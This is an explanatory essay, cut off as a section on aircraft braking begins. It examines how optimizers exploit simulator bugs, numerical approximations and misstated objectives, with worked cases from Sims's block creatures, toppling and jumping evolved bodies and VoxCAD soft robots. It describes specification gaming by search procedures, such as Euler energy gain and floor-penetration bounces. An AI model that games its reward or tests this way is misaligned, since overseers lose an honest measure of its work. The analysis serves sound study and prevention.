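# Simulator bugs and physical approximations as causes of documented specification gaming

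## How simulators go wrong and how to tell the causes apart

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated objective of a task without achieving what the designer intended. It is common when a computer searches for behaviour inside a simulator, a program that computes how a system such as a robot would move. Every simulator differs from the system it imitates. Some differences are coding mistakes. Others are approximations that the simulator's designers chose because exact physics would take too long to compute or because nobody has the exact equations. A search that tries thousands of behaviours tends to find those that score higher because of these differences. An exploit is a behaviour that scores highly only because of an error in the simulator, the scoring code or the objective.

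Researchers often share these cases as funny stories about bugs. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from people who run evolutionary searches, and several of them depend on faulty physics. The word "bug" covers several kinds of error, and anyone who wants to prevent further exploits has to know which kind allowed the earlier ones.

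### Why search selects favourable errors

An optimizer is any procedure that searches for high-scoring behaviour, usually by testing policies. A policy is the rule, often a neural network, that maps what an agent observes to what it does. The optimizer generates a policy, the simulator computes what happens when a body follows it, and scoring code turns the result into a number. The optimizer then keeps the policies with the best scores and tries variations on them.

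An evolutionary algorithm runs this loop on a population. Lehman and colleagues describe a program that copies a digital genome, changes the copy at random, and breeds from the individuals that do best on a "fitness function", such as the distance a legged robot walks before it falls. Reinforcement learning more often adjusts a single policy gradually towards actions that earned more reward. Both methods select only on the score, so a metre gained through a fault in the simulated floor counts as much as a metre gained by walking.

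To see what follows, write

measured score = true score + error

where the true score is what the same policy would earn if nothing were wrong with the simulator or the scoring. Suppose there are 1,000 candidates. Their true scores average 100 points with a standard deviation of 20, and the simulator adds to each an independent error that averages zero with a standard deviation of 10. Both follow the normal curve. This is a fairly good simulator, and it has no bias at all. Yet the candidate with the highest measured score will, on average, measure about 172 and be worth about 158. The error averages nothing across the thousand and more than 14 points for the winner, because a candidate gets to the top partly by being good and partly by having a lucky error.

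*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named the effect. If all the candidates are equally good, the winner of three looks better than it is by 0.85 standard deviations of the error, and the winner of ten by 1.54. Real differences between candidates shrink the effect. For three candidates spaced one standard deviation apart, the 2006 paper gave a figure of 0.22. In a 2007 *Correction*, Smith and Winkler raised it to 0.54 after Tim Nieman pointed out an error, which they traced to their simulation model.

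*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's measured score is at least as high as that of the truly best candidate, because it won, and its true score is at most as high. The winner's error, meaning its measured score minus its true score, is therefore at least as large as the best candidate's error. The noise has no bearing on which candidate is truly best, so the best candidate's error averages zero, and the winner's error must average zero or more.

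*Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning* (Muratore, Gienger and Peters, 2019) describes a robotics version of this problem, called the simulation optimization bias. The bias is the score an optimizer can expect to reach on a finite sample of simulators, minus the best average score any policy could achieve over the full distribution they are drawn from. The paper shows that the bias is never negative, even when the errors in masses or friction coefficients are unbiased.

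A simulator error that raises every candidate's score equally does not change the ranking. For example, gravity that is one per cent too weak helps all jumpers about equally. The dangerous errors are those that only a few behaviours trigger.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that the optimizer's choice is sound and only the estimate attached to it is too high. That is true in the example above, where the winner is worth about 158 and the best candidate would be worth about 165. But suppose one candidate instead had a true score of 5 and a behaviour that triggered a fault in the collision code worth 1,000 extra points. The average error over the population would rise by only one point. The choice would then be as bad as the estimate, because the optimizer would return a policy that measures about 1,005 and is worth 5.

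The difference lies in the tail of the error distribution, meaning how often very large errors occur. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found that maximizing a proxy for a goal does only mild damage when errors are normally distributed. Under power-law errors, where huge values are much more common, the proxy can become negatively correlated with the goal. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains why. When two independent heavy-tailed quantities add up to a large total, one extreme value most likely supplied nearly all of it. In many such cases, optimizing the proxy as hard as possible is no better than not optimizing.

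Both results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops this assumption and constructs a case in which large errors accompany low true values. In that case, optimising the proxy harder brings the true value closer to its minimum. Physics simulators plausibly resemble this case, since a body that twitches violently enough to break the contact calculation is seldom also a good walker. But the theorems concern abstract proxies, and how well they fit physics engines is a matter of judgement.

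High average accuracy does little to stop a policy from exploiting a simulator's errors. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue this for learned simulators, which are fitted to data rather than written from physical equations. Such a simulator can predict 99% of events correctly and fail on one transition that a policy learns to visit repeatedly. They therefore judge a simulator by its worst case, the largest gap over all policies between a policy's value in the simulator and its value in the real world.

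### The layers of a simulated task

Errors can enter a simulation at several levels. *PHYFU* (Xiao, Liu and Wang, 2023), a study of automated testing for physics engines, illustrates these levels with a robot arm dropping a ball.

The bottom layer is the physical equations, in which gravity changes the ball's velocity and velocity changes its position. The next layer is the numerical method. A computer cannot follow continuous time, so the method divides simulated time into intervals, called time steps, and updates the ball's state once per step. The third layer is the code that carries out the method. The task and scoring code surrounds the physics. It places the ball, determines when the episode ends and reads the result. The top layer is the objective, which is what the designer chose to reward, such as the distance fallen in one second.

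Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, count the training environment as part of the task specification, alongside the reward. On that view a mistake at any of these levels misspecifies the task, and it makes sense to study them together. But the levels fail in different ways. There are five causes to tell apart, here with an invented example of each:

- An implementation bug is code that departs from its own design. The design has friction oppose motion, a programmer drops a minus sign, and a sliding robot speeds up.
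- A numerical approximation is error from solving the chosen equations with finite time steps, tolerances or precision. A simulated swing rises a little higher on every pass because each step overshoots the arc.
- A modelling approximation is error in the chosen equations themselves, which remains when a computer solves them exactly. The designers leave out air resistance, and a robot with sails for legs sprints.
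- A fault in the simulated program is a bug that belongs to the game under emulation, so that a perfect emulator (a program that imitates the original machine) reproduces it. An old racing game credits a lap to any car that reverses over the finish line.
- A misstated objective is a score that rewards the wrong thing even in a perfect simulator. A delivery drone earns a point per parcel lifted, and it lifts the same parcel all day.

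### Tests that separate the causes

Go back to the ball and let it fall from rest for one second. The simplest numerical method, Euler's method, moves the ball through each step at the speed it had when the step began. Suppose also that in a second copy of the program somebody typed 8.9 instead of 9.8 for the strength of gravity. The two programs give these distances:

| Time step | Correct code | Code with the typing error |
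|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 4.41 m | 4.01 m |
| 0.05 s | 4.66 m | 4.23 m |
| 0.01 s | 4.85 m | 4.41 m |
| 0.001 s | 4.90 m | 4.45 m |

The exact solution of the intended equations is 4.90 m. The correct code's result starts half a metre short and approaches 4.90 m as the time step shrinks, so its error came from numerical approximation. The mistyped code also converges, but to the wrong value. If the real object is light enough that air resistance limits it to 7 m/s, it falls only about 3.8 m. Neither shrinking the time step nor fixing the typo will produce that figure, because the equations omit air resistance.

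A natural first question about an exploit is whether it would also work in reality. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot arm whose task was to stack a red block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. A real arm could earn the same reward by flipping a real block, so the cause is the misstated objective rather than the simulator's physics.

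When the real system is itself a program, such as an old video game, it has no physical counterpart, so the comparison is with the original machine. If the original machine, or an emulator known to be faithful, gives the same points for the same button presses, the emulator is not at fault. The fault is then in the game itself if it departs from what its makers designed; otherwise, the researcher chose a poor score to maximize.

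If the behaviour would fail in reality, the next step is to check whether the code departs from its design. Engineers call this code verification. The National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012), a standard source, defines it as determining whether the program correctly implements the intended algorithms. The usual technique is to run the program on problems with known answers. Where no known answer exists, the checker can manufacture one by choosing a solution and working out which inputs would produce it. The checker looks at how fast the error shrinks as well as how big it is. In theory, the error in Euler's method should halve when the time step halves, and with the correct code in the table it does (0.49 m, then 0.25 m). With the mistyped code, the error falls only from 0.90 m to 0.67 m and eventually stalls at 0.45 m. This failure to converge lets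 the checker detect the mistake without reading the source code.

If the code is sound, the next check is whether the effect vanishes when the time step shrinks or the precision rises. This is solution verification, which estimates or bounds the numerical error of a particular computed result. ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a teaching module from the American engineering society, lists round-off, unfinished iteration and discretization (dividing time and space into pieces) among these errors. Running more solver iterations is therefore another test.

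The last step is validation, which compares a model's predictions with measurements of the real system. If a behaviour persists when the equations are solved exactly but doesn't match the measurements, that points to a modelling approximation. *What is Verification and Validation?*, from NAFEMS, an association of simulation engineers, treats verification as a matter of mathematics and validation as a matter of physics. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, had already distinguished checking codes from checking individual calculations, and numerical errors from errors in the conceptual model.

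The order matters because the time-step test can mislead by itself. Many simulators use penalty contact, a method that lets bodies overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a spring-like force. If a collision routine has a bug that returns the wrong force only when the overlap is deep, small time steps prevent the deep overlaps that trigger it. The exploit then disappears on refinement and looks like the result of a numerical approximation. A bug that adds a fixed impulse at every step gets worse on refinement, because there are more steps.

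How one reruns the episode also matters. Replaying the recorded actions with a finer time step keeps the behaviour fixed, but motion with many contacts is sensitive to small differences, and the actions may fail just because the body has drifted a centimetre off its original path. Letting the policy choose new actions during the rerun avoids that problem but loses the one-to-one comparison. Neither method shows whether a new search would find the same exploit or a different one.

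A verified simulator offers less assurance than the word "verified" suggests when an optimizer will run in it. According to the National Research Council, the conclusions of a code-verification study apply only to the inputs and output quantities chosen for it, and an optimizer soon moves outside those inputs. The Council also reports that tight two-sided error bounds exist for one well-behaved class of linear equations but are lacking for problems with nonlinearities and coupled phenomena. Collision and sliding are nonlinear, so for most simulated robots an engineer can estimate the numerical error but cannot guarantee a limit on it.

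Automated testing has a similar limit. Xiao and colleagues fed generated starting states to four physics engines and checked the results against physical laws. They found 5,932 inputs that led to wrong simulations, with causes throughout the software stack. But their method assumes a system without friction or chaotic motion, and that assumption fails for a walking robot, which depends on friction at every step.

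### Why "bug or approximation" is too coarse

The engineers' terms cover three of the five causes. Code verification checks for implementation bugs, solution verification for numerical approximations, and validation for modelling approximations. A fault in the simulated program passes all three checks, because an emulator that reproduces the fault is working correctly. A misstated objective also passes all three. Sorting exploits into only bugs and approximations therefore misclassifies both of these causes.

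The split also groups numerical errors with terms missing from the equations. More computation reduces numerical errors, but it doesn't correct for a missing term and may even make the resulting exploit more reliable.

Existing classifications do not separate these causes. Lehman and colleagues put misspecified fitness functions in one group and "unintended debugging" in another. The debugging group includes plain coding faults, but also swimming creatures that gained speed from the accumulated error of Euler's method. Lehman and colleagues call that error a bug, although it is a normal result of the method. Software engineers use the word just as broadly. *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs* (2025) attributes 168 of 885 bugs, or 19%, to incomplete modelling of physical features. In *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems*,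 Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) sort 500 video clips of physics failures by what the viewer sees, and violations of gravity are the largest category at 40%. Sorting by appearance is useful for detection but does not identify the cause, because a car hovering over a street could result from a sign error, a loose tolerance or a deliberate shortcut and look the same in the clip.

Some cases are hard to assign to any of the five causes. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) give an unusually complete diagnosis of one in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. A robot policy puts a can into a basket and lets go. Within one physics step of 4 milliseconds, the can's speed jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s, the can flies out, and the benchmark records a failure. This error lowers the policy's score, so it is not an exploit, but exploits can be diagnosed the same way. The researchers replayed episodes bit for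 bit, then changed one setting at a time. They found that PhysX, Nvidia's physics engine, was reporting overlaps of about two centimetres between objects that did not touch.

The false contacts came from a fixed threshold in the engine's distance calculation. Version 5.3.1 treats a triangle as having no area when the square of a certain product of its sides is at most 2^-23. This affects triangles smaller than roughly 1.7 square centimetres, including pieces of a thin basket wall. Given the recorded positions of 20 false contacts, the old threshold reproduced all 20. The threshold in version 5.4.0, 2^-46, produced none and left four genuine contacts unchanged.

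This could be a numerical approximation or an implementation bug. The program did what its code prescribes, and tightening a tolerance fixed the problem, which is characteristic of a numerical approximation. But 2^-23 is the spacing of single-precision numbers just above 1, and 2^-46 is its square. Since the quantity being tested is itself a square, it looks like somebody forgot to square the constant in the old version, which would make this an implementation bug. The values make a bug more likely, but only a statement of what the threshold was for could settle the question.

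Simulator designers often leave no written statement of what they intended. An implementation bug is a mismatch between the code and its design, and without a written design, the code is the only record of that intent. For example, leaving air resistance out of a simulator is a modelling approximation if the designers did it to save time, but a bug if they meant to include it and forgot. The program is the same in both cases, so an optimizer will find the same behaviours in it.

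A later patch is also weak evidence of the cause, because developers fix bugs and refine approximations alike by changing the code. If the program still runs, one can test it without a design document by shrinking the step, raising the precision and comparing the results with measurements. These tests may be impossible for an old experiment that survives only as an anecdote, and someone's recollection of a "bug" is not enough to identify the cause.

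## Evolved virtual creatures: block creatures and soft robots

In the early 1990s Karl Sims, who worked in computer graphics, evolved block animals that swam, walked and jumped in a simulated world. Some of the most retold exploits come from this work. They include several kinds of motion that are impossible in real physics and one that is possible. Their causes differ, and the surviving accounts are good enough to tell most of them apart.

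### Bodies, controllers and physics in Sims's system

*Evolved Virtual Creatures* (Sims, 1994) describes an evolutionary algorithm that bred a population of several hundred block creatures for tasks such as swimming. Offspring could combine the genes of two parents. Earlier researchers had mostly tuned controllers for hand-designed bodies. Sims evolved body and controller together, so a limb and the wiring that drives it could change at the same time.

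A creature's genome lists its blocks, their sizes and the joints between them. It also describes a small network in each block that reads joint angles, contacts and light, and computes muscle forces. A typical run had 300 creatures, kept the best fifth of each generation and lasted 50 to 100 generations. It involved up to 30,000 tests of about ten simulated seconds each, or more than three days of simulated time. A parallel supercomputer finished the run in about three hours, too fast for anyone to watch every test.

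The published simulator has several parts, each of which can fail differently. One routine computes how the joints accelerate under the muscle forces. The integrator turns those accelerations into motion by advancing time in steps, typically one to five per thirtieth of a second. Collision code detects overlapping blocks and shortens the step if an overlap would exceed a tolerance. It applies a sudden impulse in fast collisions and a spring-like force in slow ones. The simulator also applies friction at the ground. For swimming, Sims turned gravity off and added a drag force to represent water.

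A muscle's maximum strength depends on the larger of the two blocks it joins, so a small flap on a big trunk gets a strong muscle. The controller updates twice in every physics step, and Sims describes no limit on how quickly a muscle can reverse, although real muscles and motors have one.

### Creatures that fell over

The best-known failure came from the scoring rule, not from faulty physics. Sims first scored walkers by their average speed over the ground during a ten-second test. According to Lehman and colleagues, evolution produced tall, rigid bodies that toppled, and some somersaulted to keep up their speed for longer. A thin pole 10 m high that tips over without slipping moves its centre 5 m sideways, averaging 0.5 m/s over the test. A pole twice as high scores twice as much, and it needs no muscles.

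A real pole would earn the same score, so the cause is a misstated objective, which better physics would not have fixed. Sims instead changed the test so that, before scoring, each creature settled with friction and muscles switched off until its centre of mass stopped sinking. The literary scholar Hayles, in *The Power of Simulation*, describes another change, made for contests in which two creatures competed for a cube. Tall creatures could win by falling onto the cube, so Sims made taller ones start further back.

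Fixing one flaw in a scoring rule can introduce another. Lehman and colleagues report that Peter Krcah, who evolved jumpers on a different simulator, first scored creatures by the highest point their centre of gravity reached. Some runs produced tall towers that never moved. Krcah then scored creatures by the height of the block that had started lowest. Evolution produced long thin poles with heavy heads. The pole kicked its foot off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air and earned an almost tenfold better score.

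*Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies and Controllers* describes similar trouble in Taylor and Massey's 1999–2000 rebuild of Sims's system, which used MathEngine, a commercial physics engine. Taylor and Massey rewarded swimmers for the distance their centre of mass moved. Some runs settled on creatures that gave one push and coasted to a halt. In others, the creatures started folded up and unfolded in one direction, which shifted their centre of mass without any swimming. Neither trick depends on an error in the engine. Taylor and Massey tried other measures, such as the distance covered by whichever body part had moved least, and concluded that even a simple-sounding behaviour takes considerable trial and error to specify.

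### Why twitching pays

Lehman and colleagues report that Euler's method, the first one Sims's simulator used, worked well for typical motion, but its errors could add up during fast motion. These errors let some swimmers propel themselves at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts.

A block on a frictionless spring shows where the energy comes from. Call its position x and its speed v. Let w be its angular frequency, which is 2π times the number of cycles per second. The spring then accelerates the block by −w²x. Forward Euler, the version of the method in the falling-ball example, computes both updates from the values at the start of a step of length h:

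new x = x + hv

new v = v − hw²x

The block's energy, per unit of mass, is E = ½(v² + w²x²). Putting the new values into this formula gives

new E = ½[(v − hw²x)² + w²(x + hv)²]

When one multiplies this out, the two terms containing xv cancel, because one is −2hw²xv and the other is +2hw²xv. The rest collects into

new E = (1 + w²h²) E

So every step multiplies the energy by the same factor, which is greater than one. In a plot of wx against v, the true motion follows a circle whose radius increases with the energy. Each forward Euler step follows the tangent, so it ends outside the circle, at a higher energy.

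The spring's energy grows only slightly in a single step, but a simulator takes many steps. The following table gives the factor by which the energy grows in one simulated second.

| Time step | 1 cycle per second | 10 cycles per second |
|---|---|---|
| 1/150 s | 1.30 | 3 × 10^10 |
| 1/300 s | 1.14 | 390,000 |
| 1/1,500 s | 1.03 | 14 |
| 1/15,000 s | 1.003 | 1.30 |

These figures are illustrative, not Sims's data. The accounts include neither the early simulator's time step nor the frequency of the twitching. The example assumes a generously small step of 1/150 s, the finest that Sims gives as typical for the published system.

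In one second the energy grows by a factor of roughly e^(w²h). The exponent is proportional to the step and to the square of the frequency. For the 10-cycle motion to behave as well as the 1-cycle motion did at 1/150 s, the step must therefore be a hundred times smaller, as the bottom row shows.

This also explains how the fault could go unnoticed in ordinary swimming. If drag removes energy from a moving body at a rate r per second, forward Euler adds energy overall only when w²h exceeds r. If r is 1, a drifting oscillation would keep 37% of its energy after a second. With a step of 1/150 s, the integration error adds energy at a rate of 0.26 per second for motion at one cycle per second and 26 at ten, and it balances drag at about two cycles per second. A creature that paddles slowly therefore seems to swim in slightly thinner water, while one that twitches faster than this gains more energy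 from the error than it loses to drag.

A block creature's joint can act like a spring if the creature's network feeds the joint's angle, with its sign reversed, into that joint's muscle, which then pulls the joint back towards the middle. Random mutation can easily produce this connection. Unlike in a free spring, the cap on muscle strength would stop the energy from growing without limit, so no swimmer gained a factor of 3 × 10^10. The energy in the joint moves the body only when the flapping part pushes against the water, which it does more often the faster it flaps. Small parts were probably good at this because they are light and, if the early system set muscle strength as the published one does, could have strong muscles.

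### Whether the Euler error was a bug

Lehman and colleagues call this error a "bug", and their term deserves some weight because Sims co-wrote the paper. But the label fails the tests for separating causes.

The swimming would fail in real water, so the objective did not cause the problem. Nothing in the account suggests that the code departed from its design, which called for Euler's method. The derivation shows that even a correct implementation of forward Euler adds energy to everything that oscillates. This effect shrinks with the time step and vanishes as the step approaches zero, as the error of a numerical approximation does.

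This can still be called a bug in a loose sense, but the fix was a smaller time step or a different method rather than a corrected line of code.

A better objection concerns the order of two lines of code. Many simulators use semi-implicit Euler, which updates the speed first and then moves the block at the new speed. With this method, the energy of a free spring fluctuates slightly but does not grow, provided wh stays below 2. If Sims intended to use it but typed the lines in the wrong order, the program would contain an implementation bug. If the early simulator did update speed first, the derivation above does not apply and the free energy must have entered somewhere else, perhaps through the drag force. Lehman and colleagues mention only a "simple Euler method", which most naturally means the forward version. Numerical approximation is the most likely cause whichever version the simulator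 used.

The published system replaced Euler's method with a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg integrator, which samples the forces several times within each step and combines the samples so that most of the error cancels. The classical fourth-order Runge-Kutta method, a close relative, would lose about one per cent of the 10-cycle spring's energy per second at a step of 1/150 s. The Fehlberg version also uses an extra evaluation to estimate its own error and shortens the step when the estimate is too large. This may matter more for an evolving population than the smaller error. With a fixed step, there is some frequency at which the errors benefit a creature, and a search can find it, whereas an adaptive step gets shorter as the creature twitches faster.

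Taylor and Massey's engine handled joints and contacts by a more general method than Sims's, but they ran it at a time step of 0.05 s, and some creatures moved too violently for the solver to converge. The integrator then produced wrong velocities, and the body parts flew apart in random directions. An exploding creature covers a lot of distance, so it could have scored well without a safeguard. Taylor and Massey counted the engine's warnings, looked for implausibly high speeds and stopped the test of any creature that crossed a threshold. Based on later work with other engines, they expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need such checks.

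### Blows against the creature's own body

Lehman and colleagues also describe a bug that let creatures jump impossibly high. When a creature knocked the corners of two of its own blocks together in a certain way, an error in the code for collision detection and response threw it into the air.

Corners are difficult for such code to handle. When two flat faces meet, there is one obvious direction to push the blocks apart. When corners meet, a tiny movement can change which direction is the shortest way out, so the programmer has to write special rules. A mistake in those rules may not affect ordinary contacts. The scoring made matters worse because Sims describes judging jumpers by the greatest height their lowest part reached, and a single faulty collision in ten seconds could produce a high score. Averaging over the whole test, which Sims mentions as an alternative, would have reduced that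 collision's effect.

An implementation bug best explains this case, because no designer would choose a rule that launches a body when its corners touch. However, the early collision code is not available to inspect, and a coarse geometric approximation could have had the same effect.

The paddle story is less well sourced. Hayles writes, without citing a source, that some creatures grew paddle-like appendages and moved by hitting themselves with them, exploiting a bug in how the simulated world defined conservation of momentum. The passage from Sims that follows in the essay is a general warning that evolving creatures will inevitably find and exploit energy leaks and even round-off errors, with no mention of paddles or momentum. The story is also absent from Sims's technical descriptions of the system, and Lehman and colleagues, including Sims, describe corners instead of paddles. Sims's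 project page does link to a video of "bloopers" that shows unexpected methods of cheating.

The explanation is physically sound. When one part of a body strikes another, the two parts push each other equally hard in opposite directions, so the blow can bend the body but cannot change the velocity of its centre of mass. If the collision code applied the push to the trunk but not the opposite push to the paddle, a 10 kg creature would gain 0.2 m/s from each blow of 2 kg m/s. After ten blows, it would be travelling at 2 m/s without having pushed against anything outside itself.

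A forgotten opposing force would certainly be a bug, but Hayles's word "defined" could also refer to a poor equation, and the cause could also be a numerical error. If a simulator tracks every block separately, equal and opposite forces cancel exactly at any step size. Sims's published system tracks joint angles instead, so a creature can gain or lose a little momentum in a finite step even when every force has an equal and opposite one.

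Even a creature that moves along the ground by hitting itself is weak evidence of a simulator bug. A person on a swivel chair can cross a room by jerking back and forth, because friction holds the chair in place during a gentle movement but lets it slide during a sharp one. A simulated creature on a floor with friction could move the same way by hitting itself, without breaking any physical law. Hayles does not say whether the paddlers moved on land or in water.

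The paddle and corner accounts may also describe the same fault, since in both, creatures strike their own bodies and gain motion they should not have. The evidence is better for the corner case, and the cause of the paddle case remains undetermined.

### Water that never moves

The published water model is a simplification, so the swimming was not realistic even with a new integrator. The simulator applies a force to each exposed surface that opposes the surface's motion through the water. This force is proportional to the surface's area and to the speed at which it moves face-on. Sims acknowledged that the model leaves out the motion of the fluid but judged it good enough for realistic-looking swimming, a reasonable standard for computer graphics.

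The omission is a modelling approximation, so a smaller time step would not remove it. In Sims's simulation every stroke meets still water, whereas real water keeps moving after a flap pushes it. A real flap that reverses quickly runs into its own wake, and a real tail moves through water that the front of the body has already stirred. The simulation could therefore overstate the performance of some swimmers and understate that of others, and only a comparison with measurements or with a simulation that models the water's motion would show which.

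The drag law in Sims's water also ruled out a swimming technique that real animals can use. When drag is proportional to speed, a flap that moves twice as fast pushes twice as hard for half as long, so the total push depends only on how far it travels. A fast backward stroke and a slow return along the same path therefore cancel out if the body barely moves meanwhile. In real water, at the size of a fish or a dog, drag grows roughly with the square of speed, so the fast stroke produces more total push than the slow return. Modelling approximations can remove real abilities as well as add false ones, but only the false ones show up in an optimizer's results.

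Taylor and Massey happened to run a partial check on this. In their simulation, water resistance was proportional to the square of speed, and bodies were made of rounded cylinders instead of Sims's boxes. They still got many snake-like swimmers, as Sims had, so this way of swimming does not seem to depend on one particular drag law. But both models leave out the movement of the fluid, so the similar results cannot show whether that omission matters.

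### Soft robots and the length of a step

Nearly twenty years later, another group ran into a time-step problem in a simulator that did not use forward Euler. In *Unshackling Evolution* (2013), Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cubes called voxels, in most runs within a 10 by 10 by 10 grid. Some voxels act as muscle, swelling and shrinking by 20% in a fixed rhythm, in one of two opposite phases. Others are passive and either soft or stiff. The genome is a network that takes a voxel's coordinates and returns whether the voxel is filled and with which material. Each robot was scored on how far its centre of mass moved in ten muscle cycles. Each run evolved a population of 30 robots for 1,000 generations.

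Lehman and colleagues describe a flaw in how the simulator used in this work set its time steps. To save computing time, it based the length of each step on the number of cells in a body. It treated bodies with many cells as less stable and gave them short steps, while bodies with few cells got long ones. Evolution reduced the robots to a few cells, and their lowest cells could then sink deep into the ground between steps without the simulator detecting a collision. At the next step, the simulator pushed the sunken cells out hard. This gave the robots free energy, and they vibrated and drifted swiftly across the ground.

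Hiller and Lipson (2012) document the simulator, VoxCAD, in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*. It models a body as a lattice of masses joined by elastic beams. They preferred an Euler method to Runge-Kutta because a method that samples ahead is poorly suited to thousands of voxels and a floor that alternately grips and slips. Their equations use the semi-implicit variant, which updates momentum before position, so a free spring in VoxCAD does not gain energy in the way the twitching swimmers may have. The simulation is more vulnerable to energy errors at the floor, because the force there switches on abruptly.

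VoxCAD uses penalty contact for the floor, meaning that a spring force pushes back on any voxel that sinks into it. Hiller and Lipson could not make the floor arbitrarily stiff, because a stiffer spring requires a shorter time step and so slows the simulation. Instead, they gave the floor under each voxel the same stiffness as that voxel. They state that this permits "significant floor penetration in some cases" but consider the qualitative behaviour appropriate. Sinking into the floor is therefore part of the design, and a soft floor need not create energy, because an ideal spring, solved exactly, returns only the energy it has absorbed.

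### One bounce at two step sizes

A single cell can show how a long time step breaks this balance. Suppose the cell weighs 1 gram and hits the floor at 1 m/s, the speed it would reach by falling about 5 cm. The floor pushes back with 1 newton for every millimetre of overlap. The example leaves out damping, and also gravity, which is negligible beside these forces. In the exact solution, the cell sinks 1 mm into the floor, comes back up and leaves at 1 m/s, about 3 milliseconds after it first touched the floor.

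With steps of 0.1 milliseconds, the cell travels 0.1 mm per step, so it is no more than 0.1 mm deep when the simulator first detects contact. The simulator updates speed first and then position, and the first push changes the cell's speed by at most 1%. The cell slows, reverses and leaves about thirty steps later, within 0.2% of the correct speed.

With steps of 1.5 milliseconds, the cell travels 1.5 mm at a time. Suppose that at one step it is exactly at the surface, so there is no overlap and no push. One step later it is 1.5 mm deep, which is deeper than it would go in the true motion. The floor pushes with 1.5 newtons, which accelerates a 1-gram cell at 1,500 m/s². Over a whole step that adds 2.25 m/s upwards, so the cell's velocity changes from 1 m/s downwards to 1.25 m/s upwards. The next step carries it clear of the floor. It has gained 56% in energy and would rise to 8 cm after a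 fall of 5 cm.

| | Exact solution | Step of 0.1 ms | Step of 1.5 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel per step at 1 m/s | – | 0.1 mm | 1.5 mm |
| Speed after the bounce | 1 m/s | 0.998 to 1.002 m/s | 0.80 to 1.25 m/s |

The last column gives a range because the result depends on timing. If the simulator first detects the cell 1.2 mm below the floor's surface, the push adds only 1.8 m/s and the cell leaves at 0.8 m/s, slower than it arrived. Averaged over all possible depths of first detection, the energy gain is only about 7%, so a randomly chosen bouncing body would gain little from the error. But evolution keeps bodies whose rhythm brings them to the floor at moments when the error adds energy. This is the selection of favourable errors described earlier, acting here on timing differences of milliseconds.

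However, the published rule for choosing the time step does not quite match the story. Hiller and Lipson compute the natural frequency of every bond between two voxels from the bond's stiffness and the lighter of the two masses. The step must be shorter than 1/(2πw), where w is the highest of these frequencies in the body. This limit does not depend on the number of cells, so a robot of five cells and a robot of five hundred get the same step if their stiffest bonds and lightest masses are alike. For a spring as stiff as the floor in the example, the limit is 0.16 milliseconds, and at that step a bounce can gain at most about 0.6% in energy. A step of 1.5 milliseconds is about nine times the limit.

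Perhaps Cheney's group worked with a version that had a different rule, or perhaps the later account simplifies what happened, since dividing the same body into more and smaller cells does shorten the step. The published rule also considers only the bonds between voxels, not contact with the floor, and this gap could have affected small bodies. By Hiller and Lipson's formula, a bond between a stiff voxel and a soft one is at most twice as stiff as the soft material, but the floor pushes on a stiff voxel with that voxel's full stiffness. For a stiff foot under a soft body, with a stiffness ratio of 100 to 1 as in one of their illustrations, the rule would choose a step about seven times too long for the foot's contact with the floor, and a well-timed bounce could gain more than 40% in energy. A large body will usually have two stiff voxels touching somewhere, which shortens the step for the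 whole robot, but a body of a few cells may not. This explanation is a conjecture that anyone with the code could check in an afternoon.

On any of these readings, the exploit comes mainly from a numerical approximation. The floor spring worked as intended, and the false energy shrinks with the time step. The only doubt is about the rule for setting the time step, because its designers could have left out floor contact by choice or by oversight.

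Lehman and colleagues list three repairs:

- more damping when a cell touches the ground;
- a larger minimum size for the robots;
- a changed calculation of the time step, to reduce ground penetration.

Only the last of these addresses the cause. Damping removes the false energy only after it has appeared. To cancel the best bounce in the example, the floor would have to absorb 36% of a cell's energy at every contact, and it would absorb the same share from robots that bounce without exploiting the error. The minimum size keeps the search away from bodies for which the time step was too long, but it also excludes small robots that might have worked. Using all three still makes sense when nobody knows exactly how much each contributes, and a group with experiments to run may not have time to find out.

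The minimum size may also have mattered because one of Cheney and colleagues' experiments rewarded small bodies. It multiplied a robot's distance by one minus its share of the 1,000 possible voxels, so a robot of 400 voxels kept 60% of its score and a robot of 10 would have kept 99%. This is a sensible way to represent the effort of carrying weight, but Lehman and colleagues locate the exploit in small bodies. A legitimate part of the objective can thus push a search towards the designs for which the simulator is least reliable.

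Some of the published robots use a gait that Cheney and colleagues call the Jitter, in which a long body, often mostly of one muscle material, bounces its rear up and down and moves forward. This resembles the vibrating exploit, but it could equally be legitimate locomotion, since muscles that swell by a fifth can make a soft body bounce. Unlike with Sims's creatures, this can be tested, because Cheney and colleagues archived all the evolved robots, the source code and the parameter settings. One could rerun a Jitter robot with a time step ten times shorter and see whether it still moves forward.

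## Aircraft braking and wall-climbing game robots: coding errors in the physics

Overly long time steps probably explain both the twitching swimmers and the vibrating soft robots. Two other cases in the collection by Lehman and colleagues look more like coding errors. In one, a search for aircraft-braking programs found a way to stop an aircraft without braking it. In the other, robots in a video game walked up walls.

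### The braking task

Some critical systems run several versions of a program and take a vote, so that the correct versions can overrule a faulty one. Hiring a separate team to write each version is expensive. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming* (1998), Robert Feldt, a computer engineer at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, tried to produce the versions with genetic programming, an evolutionary algorithm in which the individuals are computer programs.

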